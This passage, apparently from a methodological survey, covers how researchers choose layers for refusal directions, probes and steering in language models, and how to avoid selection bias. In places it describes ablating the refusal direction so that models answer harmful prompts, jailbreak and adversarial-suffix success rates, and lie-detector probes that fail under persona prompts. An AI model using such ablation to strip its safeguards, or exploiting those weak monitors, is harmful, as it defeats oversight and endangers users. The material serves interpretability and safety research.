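| Llama-3 8B | 12/32 | 0.38 | 7.68 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25/80 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.021 |

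Most of the chosen layers are near the middle of the model, but the range is wide even within one family. In Llama-2, the chosen depth is 0.44 at 7 billion parameters, 0.65 at 13 billion and 0.26 at 70 billion, so the depth chosen for one model is a poor predictor of the depth chosen for another. Some layers barely met the selection criteria. Llama-3 70B's induce score corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%, and Qwen 72B's layer is two below the cut-off at 64. Slightly different thresholds or prompts could have changed which layers were chosen in these models.

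The bypass score determines which layer is chosen, but it ranks layers only as sources of a direction, because the ablation covers the whole model. Only the induce score tests the layer as a place to intervene, and the selection rule uses it just as a pass/fail threshold.

### COSMIC: comparing activations instead of replies

The first-token metric requires a list of refusal openers for each model. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also misjudges replies such as "I can do that!" and "Here's why I cannot help", and compares activations instead. The method reads activations at the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity, and uses the same layers for every candidate vector. For each candidate, it runs the model on harmless prompts with the vector added and on harmful prompts with the vector ablated.

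Let a and b be the average activations at the reading points for ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. Let a₊ be the harmless average after addition and b₋ the harmful average after ablation. The score is

cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

The first term is high when addition makes harmless prompts resemble harmful ones inside the model, and the second is high when ablation makes harmful prompts resemble harmless ones. COSMIC selects the layer and token position with the highest sum of the two terms.

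Siu and colleagues describe the method as entirely independent of the model's outputs, which is slightly too strong because it keeps the KL limit of 0.1, calculated from output probabilities. It also still excludes the last fifth of layers and needs a new filter for vectors from the last token position. That position is immediately before the reply, so a late intervention there can produce a false positive by raising the similarity without changing whether the model refuses.

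With the interventions that Arditi and colleagues used, COSMIC and the older rule chose the same layer or adjacent layers in seven of the eight models tested, although they chose different token positions in three of those. In the eighth, Gemma-2-27B, the older rule found no usable direction, and COSMIC chose layer 0, where the vector had almost no effect in either test. Siu and colleagues judge COSMIC generally competitive with the older rule but acknowledge that it sometimes does worse.

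COSMIC's advantage should appear when outputs carry no information about which prompts are harmful. The team created this situation in six models by adding to every selection prompt an instruction to refuse everything. They tested two kinds of intervention in each model. In 10 of the 12 cases, COSMIC picked the same layer and token position as it had without the instruction. In Gemma-2-27B only the token position changed. In Qwen2.5-72B the layer moved from 49 to 58 of 80, yet the new vector was almost as effective as the old one. Its effect changed by one percentage point on harmful prompts and six on harmless ones. Layers nine apart can thus be nearly interchangeable, so the number of the chosen layer does not show how much better it was than the others.

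The candidate vectors in this test still came from ordinary prompts. Several models' results became much worse when the instruction to refuse also appeared in the data used to compute the vectors. COSMIC can select a good vector without informative outputs, but only if the candidates include a good vector.

### Normalised effects and activation patching

The same shift in output can be large for one behaviour and small for another. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) corrects for this by dividing the shift by the natural gap between the two classes. Bajwa and Poesio, who take the measure from Marks and Tegmark's work on true and false statements, show the model a transcript and ask whether a behaviour such as deception is present. They record D, the probability of "YES" minus that of "NO", and calculate

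NIE = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

D_with and D_without are averages over transcripts with and without the behaviour, and D_steered is the average after steering on the transcripts without it. If these averages are 0.4, −0.6 and −0.1, the NIE is 0.5, so steering closed half the gap between D_without and D_with.

Bajwa and Poesio computed the NIE at each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers. Because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers, they chose the five consecutive layers with the highest total. These were layers 11–15 for deception and layers 6–10 for both awareness of high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). But adding up single-layer effects is risky. When they steered all five sycophancy layers at the same strength with the same kind of vector, the NIE was −0.53. This is probably because the additions accumulate in the residual stream,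 so five that are each the right size add up to one that is far too large. The model's replies also became incoherent at this setting, which fits that explanation.

Activation patching needs no direction. The experimenter runs the model on a harmful prompt and a harmless one, copies the activation at one layer from one run into the other, and lets the altered run finish. With M for a measure of refusal, the effect of patching a harmful activation into a harmless run is

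(M_patched − M_harmless) / (M_harmful − M_harmless)

This has the same form as the NIE. Copying the whole activation captures information that a difference-in-means direction would miss, but it biases the comparison towards late layers, because the last layer's activation at the last token determines the first token of the reply. Patching there therefore gives an effect of 1 in any model.

That bias matters for *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), which patched every layer of three model families after three kinds of safety training, using 256 pairs of prompts. The effect always peaked in late layers, but the peak was a poor guide to where to steer. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on written reasoning about safety, steering towards refusal at the five layers with the largest patching effects reduced successful jailbreaks by 5.8 percentage points. Steering at layers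 22–26, where the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations, reduced them by 18.8 points. The difference may arise because activations tend to grow with depth, which makes the same added vector a smaller relative change in later layers.

In Qwen3-8B, steering at the layers chosen by direction length also reduced jailbreaks more, but it caused a collapse in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Counting only refusals would have given those layers a higher score.

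Effect scores also need a control, because a large enough disturbance at almost any layer changes the output. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tests single neurons in models that process images and text. It replaces a neuron's activation with its average on safe queries, because zeroing it can give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. It compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons spread over the same layers.

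For a direction, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) used one in a multilingual model, on harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered. Adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 restored refusal in 65% of cases, against about 13% for the random vector. A sweep over layers at the same strength gave these results:

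| Layer | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal restored | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

The main experiment and the sweep differ by 15 points at layer 10, so the order of layers 5, 8 and 10 is probably noise. The drop after layer 10 is much larger, from 80% to 29% over four layers. Growing activations may explain some of it, but probably not all of it.

### How the measure of refusal changes the winner

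Experimenters measure refusal in three main ways: by the probability that the first token is one that typically opens a refusal, by searching the full reply for stock phrases, or by asking another model to judge the reply. Arditi and colleagues used the first-token probability to select directions and the other two methods to evaluate them. Their phrase search looks for 12 expressions, such as "I cannot", anywhere in the reply. Their judge, Llama Guard 2, labels the reply safe or unsafe.

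These measures can disagree in both directions. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round. The phrase search counts this as a non-refusal, and the judge counts it as safe. An altered Qwen 72B began a reply with "I cannot" but then gave the harmful outline, so the phrase search recorded a refusal and the judge recorded an unsafe answer. An intervention that changes only the opening words would score well on the first-token metric and badly with a judge. The push towards refusal in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* mostly changed only the opening words.

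Siu and colleagues' results show how much the chosen layer can change with the measure. The next table uses the same intervention throughout, affine concept editing, which works at a single layer. It sets the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts, and can then add the direction back.

| Model (total layers) | First-token metric | COSMIC | Judge model and manual inspection |
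|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B (32) | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Gemma 7B (28) | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Gemma-2 9B (42) | 23 | 24 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 15 | 19 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 72B (80) | 57 | 57 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1 70B (80) | 41 | 32 | not tested |

The choices differ by up to nine layers. The last column is less comparable because it comes from earlier work in which researchers considered only the last token position and made the final choice by eye. The type of intervention can matter more than the measure. In Llama-3.1 70B, the first-token metric selected layer 25 with Arditi and colleagues' interventions and layer 41 with affine editing.

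Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy result is an extreme case of disagreement. By the NIE, which was −0.53, steering made the model less likely to recognize sycophancy in a transcript. At the same setting, a judge model rated the sycophancy of the steered replies at 9.71 out of 10, up from about 1. The exact rating deserves little weight because it comes from 24 replies of low coherence and nobody compared the judge's ratings with human ones. Still, someone who wants to change what a model writes should choose layers by measuring how steering affects its replies.

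Even the same measure can give different results when repeated. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same trained version of Gemma-2-9B twice with the same settings, always taking the most probable token, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. A difference of a few points between two layers may therefore be only variation between runs.

### Compressed models

Developers often compress a model before deployment, by quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) or pruning (setting some weights to zero). A layer chosen on the original model may not suit the compressed one. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reran the 2024 selection rule on versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B compressed by half.

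Quantisation changed neither the chosen layer nor the token position in any of the four versions they tested. The new directions were almost identical to the originals, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. Pruning had larger effects:

| Pruned model | Method and calibration data | Layer, before → after | Cosine similarity to original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Wanda, general instructions | 14 → 14 | 0.54 |
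| Llama-2 7B | Wanda, refused harmful requests | 14 → 12 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2 7B | Magnitude | 14 → 12 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3 8B | Wanda, general instructions | 12 → 12 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3 8B | Wanda, refused harmful requests | 12 → 13 | 0.73 |

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda selects weights to remove using both the weights and activations on a calibration dataset. The layer moved by at most two, but the token position changed in all three Llama-2 versions. The change in position probably explains part of the low similarity in those versions, because directions from different positions differ even within one model. Similarity was highest in the only pruned version that kept both its layer and its position.

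Chhabra and Khalili argue that the altered direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantised ones, but their safety tests support this only weakly. Llama-2 pruned with refused requests had a similarity of just 0.35, yet the success rate of adversarial-suffix attacks rose only from 9% to 13%. It rose more, from 1% to 13%, in Llama-3 pruned with general instructions, where the similarity was 0.90. The results suggest that a layer setting can carry over to a quantised model, at least at this compression rate, but needs to be selected again for a pruned one.

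### What each score costs

Separation scores take little compute because one run per prompt gives the activations at every layer. Effect scores need a new run for every combination of candidate and prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the 2024 rule has 160 candidates, each of which requires 32 runs on harmful prompts with ablation, 32 on harmless prompts with ablation and 32 on harmless prompts with addition. The total is 15,360 runs, compared with 64 to record every layer's activations for the same prompts. Each run stops at the first token, and Arditi and colleagues report that the whole selection takes about an hour for a 72-billion-parameter model. Generating full replies of up to 512 tokens and scoring them with a judge would take far more compute. COSMIC would not reduce the number of runs, since with 100 validation prompts per class and five token positions it would need at least 32,000 for a model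 with 32 layers.

Attribution patching reduces the cost with an approximation. For a small change to an activation h, the change in the refusal measure M is roughly

(h_other − h) · ∂M/∂h

where h_other is the activation that patching would copy in. One backward pass gives the gradient ∂M/∂h for every layer at once, so there is no need to patch each layer separately. The approximation can fail when the two activations are far apart. Nguyen and colleagues used it to shortlist attention heads and then measured the shortlisted ones by exact patching.

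Separation scores might also be useful for shortlisting layers. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a correlation of 0.945 across layers between how well the refusal direction separated prompts and how strongly it steered. Both quantities rose with depth, which alone could produce a high correlation, and the full replies came only from layer 0, where steering did nothing, and layer 13, where it worked. The result supports using separation to discard unpromising layers, but it doesn't show that separation can pick the best of the remaining ones.

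## Choosing a layer and testing it on the same data

Every separation score and effect score comes from a limited number of prompts, so chance affects them all. A researcher who scores 32 layers and keeps the best one tends to pick a good layer whose score was also raised by chance. If the reported result comes from the same prompts, it includes that increase. Selection optimism is the amount by which the chosen layer's score exceeds its true value because of this selection.

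### The expected score of the best layer

Suppose that probes at all 32 layers of a model have the same true accuracy, p = 0.80. A test on n prompts measures each accuracy with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which is 0.04 for 100 prompts. No layer is better than any other, yet the measured accuracies will typically range from about 0.72 to 0.88. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of k layers has an expected score of

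p + c_k · SE

where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 32 layers c_k is about 2.07, so the expected best score is 0.88.

| Independent choices, k | c_k | Expected best score, 100 prompts | Expected best score, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.847 | 0.815 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.883 | 0.826 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.897 | 0.831 |
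| 160 | 2.67 | 0.907 | 0.834 |

Arditi and colleagues' rule selects from 160 combinations of layer and token position in Llama-3 8B, the same number of candidates as in the last row. The number of prompts matters more than the number of candidates. With 100 prompts, going from 32 candidates to 160 adds 0.024 to the expected best score, whereas with 32 candidates, cutting the prompts from 1,000 to 100 adds 0.057.

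Treating the layers as independent overstates the problem. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, and researchers test all layers on the same prompts, so the probes at layers 14 and 15 will usually misclassify the same prompts. Chance errors shared by all layers raise or lower every score together, so they don't affect which layer scores highest. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the expected excess falls to c_k · SE · √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.68, 32 layers produce the same excess as five independent ones, and the expected best score on 100 prompts is about 0.85.

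Real differences between layers reduce the bias too. For two layers with independent errors whose true accuracies differ by δ, the selection optimism is

SE · √2 · φ(δ / (SE · √2))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With 100 prompts this is 0.023 when the layers are equally good and 0.005 when they differ by 0.10, because the better layer then wins almost regardless of luck. The inflation is therefore worst on a plateau of equally good layers, where the choice itself matters least.

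Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) described the same error in brain imaging in *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience* and called it double dipping. A researcher uses a scan to find the brain regions that respond most strongly to a stimulus, then uses the same scan to report how strongly they respond. Noise alone can produce an impressive result this way. In machine learning, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that tuning a model's settings can fit the noise in a validation score, just as training can fit the noise in training data. They found that the resulting bias can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

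### Four faults and their effects

Choosing a layer on the evaluation set can produce misleading results. Three related mistakes can too, but they have different effects and need different remedies.

| Fault | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the layer on the evaluation set | Inflates the chosen layer's score | Separate selection and evaluation sets |
| Scoring a direction on the examples that defined it | Inflates every layer's score and hides the differences between layers | Score on held-out examples |
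| Splitting matched pairs between training and test | Raises or lowers scores, by different amounts at different layers | Keep each pair together |
| Choosing on data unlike the intended use | Leaves the final score unbiased but may select a poor layer | Choose on data that resembles the intended use |

### Scoring a direction on its own examples

A difference-in-means direction always separates the examples that defined it to some extent, even when the labels are meaningless. Suppose activations have d dimensions with standard deviation σ in each, and a researcher randomly labels half of n examples "harmful" and the other half "harmless". The two class means will differ slightly in every dimension by chance. Over all dimensions, these differences add up to a distance of about

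σ√(4d/n)

With 768 dimensions and 300 examples, the separation expected from noise alone is 3.2σ. Hai and Li simulated a case of this size with no true separation, and their naive estimate was 3.24 standard deviations. For normally distributed projections, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99 for a direction fitted to noise. Cross-fitting reduced their estimate to 0.50 standard deviations. This method computes the difference in means separately on two halves of the data and combines the results, so that noise found in only one half tends to cancel.

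This inflation also makes good and mediocre layers look alike. If two layers have true separations of 1σ and 2σ, their best possible AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.92. With the same dimensions and sample size, their expected AUROCs on the examples that defined the directions are about 0.991 and 0.996. The gap shrinks from 0.16 to 0.005, so sampling noise could easily reverse the layers' ranking.

Larger models are more prone to this problem because their activations have more dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 128 prompts per class, the formula gives a spurious separation of 8σ. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, which lowers this figure, but researchers cannot assume it falls far enough. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their candidate vectors on a second set of prompts.

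### Matched pairs on both sides of a split

Matched prompts control for topic and wording, but they introduce another risk. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. Each probe training example had two versions, one with a passage that agreed with the known answer and one with a passage that contradicted it.

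A random split of the individual rows often puts one version of an example in the training set and the other in the test set. The test row is then nearly a copy of a training row with the opposite label, so the probe tends to get it wrong. At layer 8, the held-out accuracy was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected by chance. It rose to 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split.

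Leakage of this kind raises scores instead when the near-copies have the same label. A safety dataset might contain the same harmful request in ten jailbreak templates. If seven versions are in the training set, a probe can recognise the other three without having learned anything general about harm. The error probably also varies by layer, since it depends on how similar the copies' activations are at each one. A leaky split can therefore change which layer appears best, and Yen concludes that accuracy on such a split cannot be used to choose a layer.

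It can be difficult to decide what counts as a copy. Hai and Li kept both sentences of each pair, and all sentences with the same context, in the same fold. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations contain information about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They never let a word appear in both training and test data, but acknowledge that a test word may still share its final token with a training word, so part of the measured accuracy could come from recognising tokens.

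### Selection data unlike the intended use

Choosing a layer on the training data does not bias a later result on held-out data, because the held-out prompts had no influence on the choice. But the chosen layer may be a poor one. A probe with more dimensions than training examples may have perfect training accuracy at every layer, in which case the choice depends on how ties are broken. Choosing the layer on a held-out part of the same dataset avoids that problem, but that part contains the same shortcuts as the rest of the dataset.

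von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, encountered this when they compared eight existing probes for lies and deception. For each probe, they took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out examples from the probe's own training data. This usually gave a layer near the middle of the model, but for two probes it would have given layers 4 and 5.

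One of those probes was trained on identical factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The other was trained on a single pair of answers, "Yes" and "No", to the question "Are you being deceptive?" In both cases the training examples differ by a few words, which early layers can probably distinguish without representing deception. A rule that prefers the earliest of several equally good layers is more likely to select such a layer.

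For these two probes, von Klinski and colleagues instead used a dataset of role-played deception to choose the layers, 22 and 36, and disclosed that this gave the two probes an advantage over the other six. The better-matched selection data did not make the probes reliable. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of 0.862 when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt, such as that of a flat-earther. When both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.438. A new probe, whose training data included examples where only the false answer obeyed instructions, had an AUROC of 0.976 on the second test. Here, changing the training data probably helped more than any choice of layer could have.

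Yen's experiment shows how far the selected layer can be from the best one. The probes were trained on questions and passages but were meant for a different task. In that task, a model split a biography containing an altered year into separate claims, and the probe had to distinguish claims that restored the true year from claims that copied the altered one. Two selection rules, one based on held-out accuracy and the other on a ratio of variances, chose layer 20 on the training task. On the biographies, the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer. Even with the leak fixed, accuracy on the training task was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82).

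The 0.98 is the best result from 21 layers, so selecting layer 28 after seeing it would be the first fault in the table. The similarity of neighbouring layers offers little protection here, because the AUROC was 0.60 at layer 18, 0.91 at layer 19 and 0.63 at layer 20. When a probe moves to a new task, the number of effective choices may therefore be close to the number of layers.

### Measured sizes

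Acharya and colleagues found that selection optimism was small. They ran 11 spelling tasks on 16 models, with about 800 examples per task and probes at 12 evenly spaced layers. To measure the optimism, they compared the highest accuracy over all layers with the accuracy when they chose the layer using other folds of the data. The difference was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task.

This agrees with the formula. At an accuracy of 0.80, 800 examples give a standard error of 0.014, and the expected maximum of 12 independent draws is 1.63 standard errors, so the excess should be at most about 0.023. Other sources of error were larger. In a preliminary check on five models, repeating a measurement with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.042.

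The choice of baseline mattered far more. When the researchers removed the question about a word's last letter from the prompt, the probe seemed to keep half of its signal relative to always guessing the most common letter. But it kept none relative to predictors that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contained.

Steering experiments often use fewer and noisier measurements. Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, steered a 32-layer model with directions for emotion concepts and counted how many of 171 security exercises it solved. Across repeated runs without steering, the percentage solved had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The direction for "calm" stood out in a screen of 29 conditions, with a gain of 6.4 points from a single run. The estimated gain fell to 2.9 points after three runs and 1.4 after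 five, then rose to 2.1 after ten.

Steering with the same direction at layer 15 seemed to gain 3.4 points after three runs and 2.3 after ten. If the ten runs include the original three, the seven new ones averaged a gain of only about 1.8. The researchers had registered a prediction that the effect would peak near layer 21, but the results show no clear peak:

| Layer | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
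| Mean gain over ten runs, percentage points | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

All five confidence intervals include zero. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reasonably interpret the results as a broad band of useful layers, but the differences within the band may be noise. The average gain across the five layers is 1.4 points. If steered runs vary as much as unsteered ones, each ten-run mean has a standard error of 0.76 from its own runs. The best of five equally good layers should then show a gain of about 2.2 points, close to the observed maximum of 2.3.

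### When the bias is too small to matter

The product c_k · SE, calculated as if all the candidates were independent, is an approximate upper limit on selection optimism, so selection cannot explain an effect several times larger. In the security exercises, steering away from "calm" at layer 15 with a strength of 0.3 lowered the score by 11.2 points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 13.2). That drop is too large to plausibly result from a lucky choice among a few layers and strengths.

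With several thousand test prompts, selection optimism is also usually too small to affect a decision about whether a monitor works at all. But it can matter in four situations where researchers might overlook it:

- The test set is small. If steering makes a model refuse 25 of 50 prompts, the standard error is 0.07, and the best of five equally good layers will exceed its true value by about 0.08.
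- The score depends on a few extreme examples. With 100 safe prompts, a detector's threshold at 1% false alarms depends on the one or two highest-scoring prompts, so the share of unsafe prompts caught is much noisier than the AUROC.
- One method searches more widely than another. A method that tries 32 layers at five strengths has 160 chances to be lucky, whereas a baseline with fixed settings has one. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the method could appear 0.11 better without any real advantage.
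- The claim is about the layer and not its score. On a plateau, a different sample could easily select a layer several places away, so even an unbiased score says little about whether layer 15 is better than layer 21.

### A procedure for choosing and testing a layer

The following steps deal with all four faults. The researcher needs to know what the probe or steering vector is for before starting, because the selection data has to resemble that use.

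1. **Divide the data into three parts.** Fit the probe or direction on the first, choose the layer on the second and report the result on the third. Divide by source, so that prompts from one benchmark, template or original request do not appear in more than one part. Keep matched pairs together.
2. **Use nested cross-validation if there is too little data.** Split the data into five folds and set one aside. Use only the other four to fit probes at every layer and select the best layer. Refit the probe at that layer on all four folds, then score it on the fold set aside. Repeat until every fold has served as the test set once, and average the five scores.
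3. **Repeat everything with shuffled labels.** Each repetition must include the search over layers. If the prompts come in pairs, swap labels within pairs so that the shuffled data keeps the same structure.
4. **Fix the layer in advance where possible.** A layer from earlier work, or a simple rule such as the middle layer, removes selection optimism completely.
5. **Report the score at every layer.** Say how many layers, token positions and strengths were candidates.
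6. **Confirm the choice on new data.** Change nothing after seeing the new results.

Nested cross-validation takes little compute for probes because the model computes the activations only once. With 32 layers, five outer folds and four inner ones, step 2 requires training 640 small classifiers to select layers and five for the final scores. For steering, the model has to generate new replies for every inner score, so a single three-way split is usually more practical.

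The five outer folds may choose different layers, so the final average measures the selection procedure rather than any particular layer. How much the folds disagree indicates how uncertain the choice is. To get one layer for deployment, the researcher runs the same selection once more on all the data.

Test data can still influence the choice of layer if the cross-validation is not fully nested. Acharya and colleagues used three folds (A, B and C here). When A was the test fold, they chose the layer by its scores on B and C. But the probe scored on B had trained on A and C, so fold A had some influence on the choice. They point this out and note that they did not run a fully nested version, which would have trained the selecting probes only on B and C. The leak is probably minor here, since the accuracies changed little between the two ways of choosing a layer.

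Fixing the layer may reduce performance, as fixing a middle layer did for three of the six models in the prompt-injection study. Hai and Li also fixed the middle layer for their main experiments and scanned all layers only in a separate test. The reduction in performance is often acceptable when the aim is to find out whether information is present, but less so when a developer needs the best possible detector.

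Plotting accuracy at every layer can show two separate effects that a single peak combines. In the spelling study, accuracy for a word's last letter rose briefly at about 10% of the model's depth and again in the second half. The early rise was similar in models of every size, but the later one was much larger in bigger models. Acharya and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the first quarter of their layers alone and on the second half alone. Model size had a clear effect in the later layers and none in the early ones, which comparing only each model's best layer would not have shown.

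### What a shuffled-label test must repeat

A test that shuffles the labels only at the chosen layer is too easy to pass. With 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, an AUROC of 0.62 would look significant at about the 2% level when compared with shuffled scores from that one layer. But the best of 32 independent layers would be expected to reach 0.62 without any signal. Each shuffled run must therefore also take the highest score across all layers.

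Yen did this for 21 layers with 2,000 shuffles, recording the highest AUROC at any layer for each shuffle. None of these maxima reached the observed one, so the p-value was 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. Taking the maximum also removes the need to correct for the number of layers afterwards. Testing each layer separately and adjusting the p-values requires far more shuffles. With 21 layers, the smallest adjusted p-value can't fall to 0.05 with fewer than 419 shuffles, so 100 shuffles could never give a significant result.

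Passing this test shows that the scores are related to the labels, but not that the probe learned the intended concept. Yen also scored the biography claims with random directions, and at layer 28 the middle 95% of their AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. The two groups of claims evidently differed in so many ways that an arbitrary direction often separated them. The result that had seemed overwhelming in the shuffled-label test was therefore much weaker when compared with random directions. Layer 18 had a p-value of 0.046 before correcting for the number of layers and 0.93 after. Only layer 28 remained significant, and only for two of the three ways Yen drew the directions.

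Repeated cross-validation can also cause false positives. Hai and Li ran their whole detection procedure on random noise, where a test at the 5% level should find a signal 5% of the time. In an earlier version of the test, they treated five splits of the same data as independent experiments, and the test found a signal in 22% to 37% of cases. Without that assumption, the rate was still 7% to 10%, because cross-validation made the scores more variable than the standard formula predicts. They had to widen the standard error by a factor of 1.4 to bring the rate down to 5% or less.

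### Choices disclosed after the fact and choices confirmed

Researchers often choose a setting after seeing results, and readers can allow for this if the paper explains how the choice was made. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Their main result uses an alteration at layer 0, which they say they chose after examining a wider range of layers and strengths. The released version of OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6% of the time with that setting, but only 37.7% when the alteration was at layer 6. This 52-point difference is far too large to come from selecting a score that was high by chance. The chosen setting is a favourable one, so readers need the wider range of results to know what is typical.

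Rubin and colleagues used separate data for selection and testing in another experiment, which asked whether a probe could find the altered sentence in an untrained network. They chose the probe's layer on data from two random seeds and tested it on the third, rotating the seeds. They selected layer 60 of 64 in all three rotations. With an alteration half as strong as in the main result, accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 10.1% for shuffled labels. They warn against treating similar results from the three rotations as three independent experiments, since each seed also helps to choose the setting for the other two. The same caution applies to error bars from nested cross-validation.

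McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics and counted how often they interrupted themselves and returned to the question. They steered with features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate components. For Llama-3.3-70B, the available autoencoder came from layer 50, but the team steered at layer 33 because the behaviour was easier to interpret there. For Gemma-2-27B, they tried layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22, where the behaviour was more common. Choosing the layer for Llama-3.3-70B this way affects some of the paper's comparisons more than others, and the team acknowledges that it could introduce bias.

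Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 replies, and the other four models each recovered in under 1%. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so luck in picking a layer cannot explain the gap. The comparison is still uneven because two models were steered at layers chosen because they showed the behaviour well, while the other three were steered at about 60% of their depth. Different layers might narrow or widen the gap.

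The bias matters less for a second experiment in the same paper. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 33 before testing the effect of switching off 26 features associated with self-correction. Both conditions used that layer, and the rate of successful recovery dropped from 3.8% to 2.8% with the features off. On prompts not used to find the features, the rate started at 5.0% and fell by between 30% and 45%.

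*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026), a study of how phrasing affects refusal, confirmed its choice of layer on new data. On two development sets, replacing activations at any layer from 51 to 55 changed the model's decision in all seven relevant cases. The study chose layer 52 from these using a criterion defined beforehand, then tested it on a third set, where it worked in all seven new cases. The later analysis used separate data again. With only seven cases, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 59%. The study tested only layer 52 on the third set, so the result doesn't show whether that layer works better than its neighbours.

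## Why the best layer for detection is often not the best for steering

Researchers often choose where to steer a model by measuring how well a probe detects the target property at each layer, then adding the steering vector at the layer with the highest score. This saves a lot of computation, but it assumes that the best layer for detection is also the best for steering. In studies that test this assumption, mostly on properties other than refusal, the two layers usually differ, though often by less than the headline results suggest.

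*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a related mismatch for factual knowledge. To locate a fact, the researchers corrupted the prompt's subject with noise, restored the original activation at one layer at a time, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. They then tried to change the fact by editing each layer's weights. The recovery from restoring a layer poorly predicted how well editing that layer worked. Such mismatches can therefore occur even when the layer is located by changing activations, rather than by a probe that only reads them.

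### How the two layers can differ

A probe's score at layer l depends on what the layers up to l have written into the residual stream. The effect of steering depends on what the remaining layers do with the change. For a small push αv and a measure M of the behaviour, the gradient used in attribution patching gives

change in M ≈ α · (v · ∂M/∂h(l))

AUROC depends on the gap between the class means and the spread within each class, but neither appears in this formula. A layer can therefore have a high AUROC even when its gradient along v is close to zero.

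Steering at the last layer leaves the least computation to influence, because only normalisation and the conversion to logits come after it. Adding αv there shifts each token's logit by roughly the same amount at every position in any text. This can make a model favour cheerful words, but it can't make the model work out a different answer. At early layers, plenty of computation remains, but the model may not have computed the property yet, so the vector may represent something simpler, such as vocabulary.

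Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured detection and steering at ten depths in three models. To steer, they pushed activations along the difference in means, with the size of the push a fixed proportion of the activation's length. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the increase in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one, and the effect on sentiment as the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0.

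| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Between layers 10 and 28, the AUROC for truthfulness barely changed, but the steering effect almost disappeared. The push at layer 28 changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than the push at layer 4 did, so it was not too weak to affect the model. Truthfulness steering also weakened in the late layers of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

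Sentiment steering stayed strong in Llama's late layers and kept growing in Qwen's, though it weakened somewhat in Gemma's. A likely reason for the contrast with truthfulness is that the sentiment measure counts particular words, whose logits late-layer steering can raise directly, whereas no fixed set of words makes an answer true.

### Changes that fade before the output

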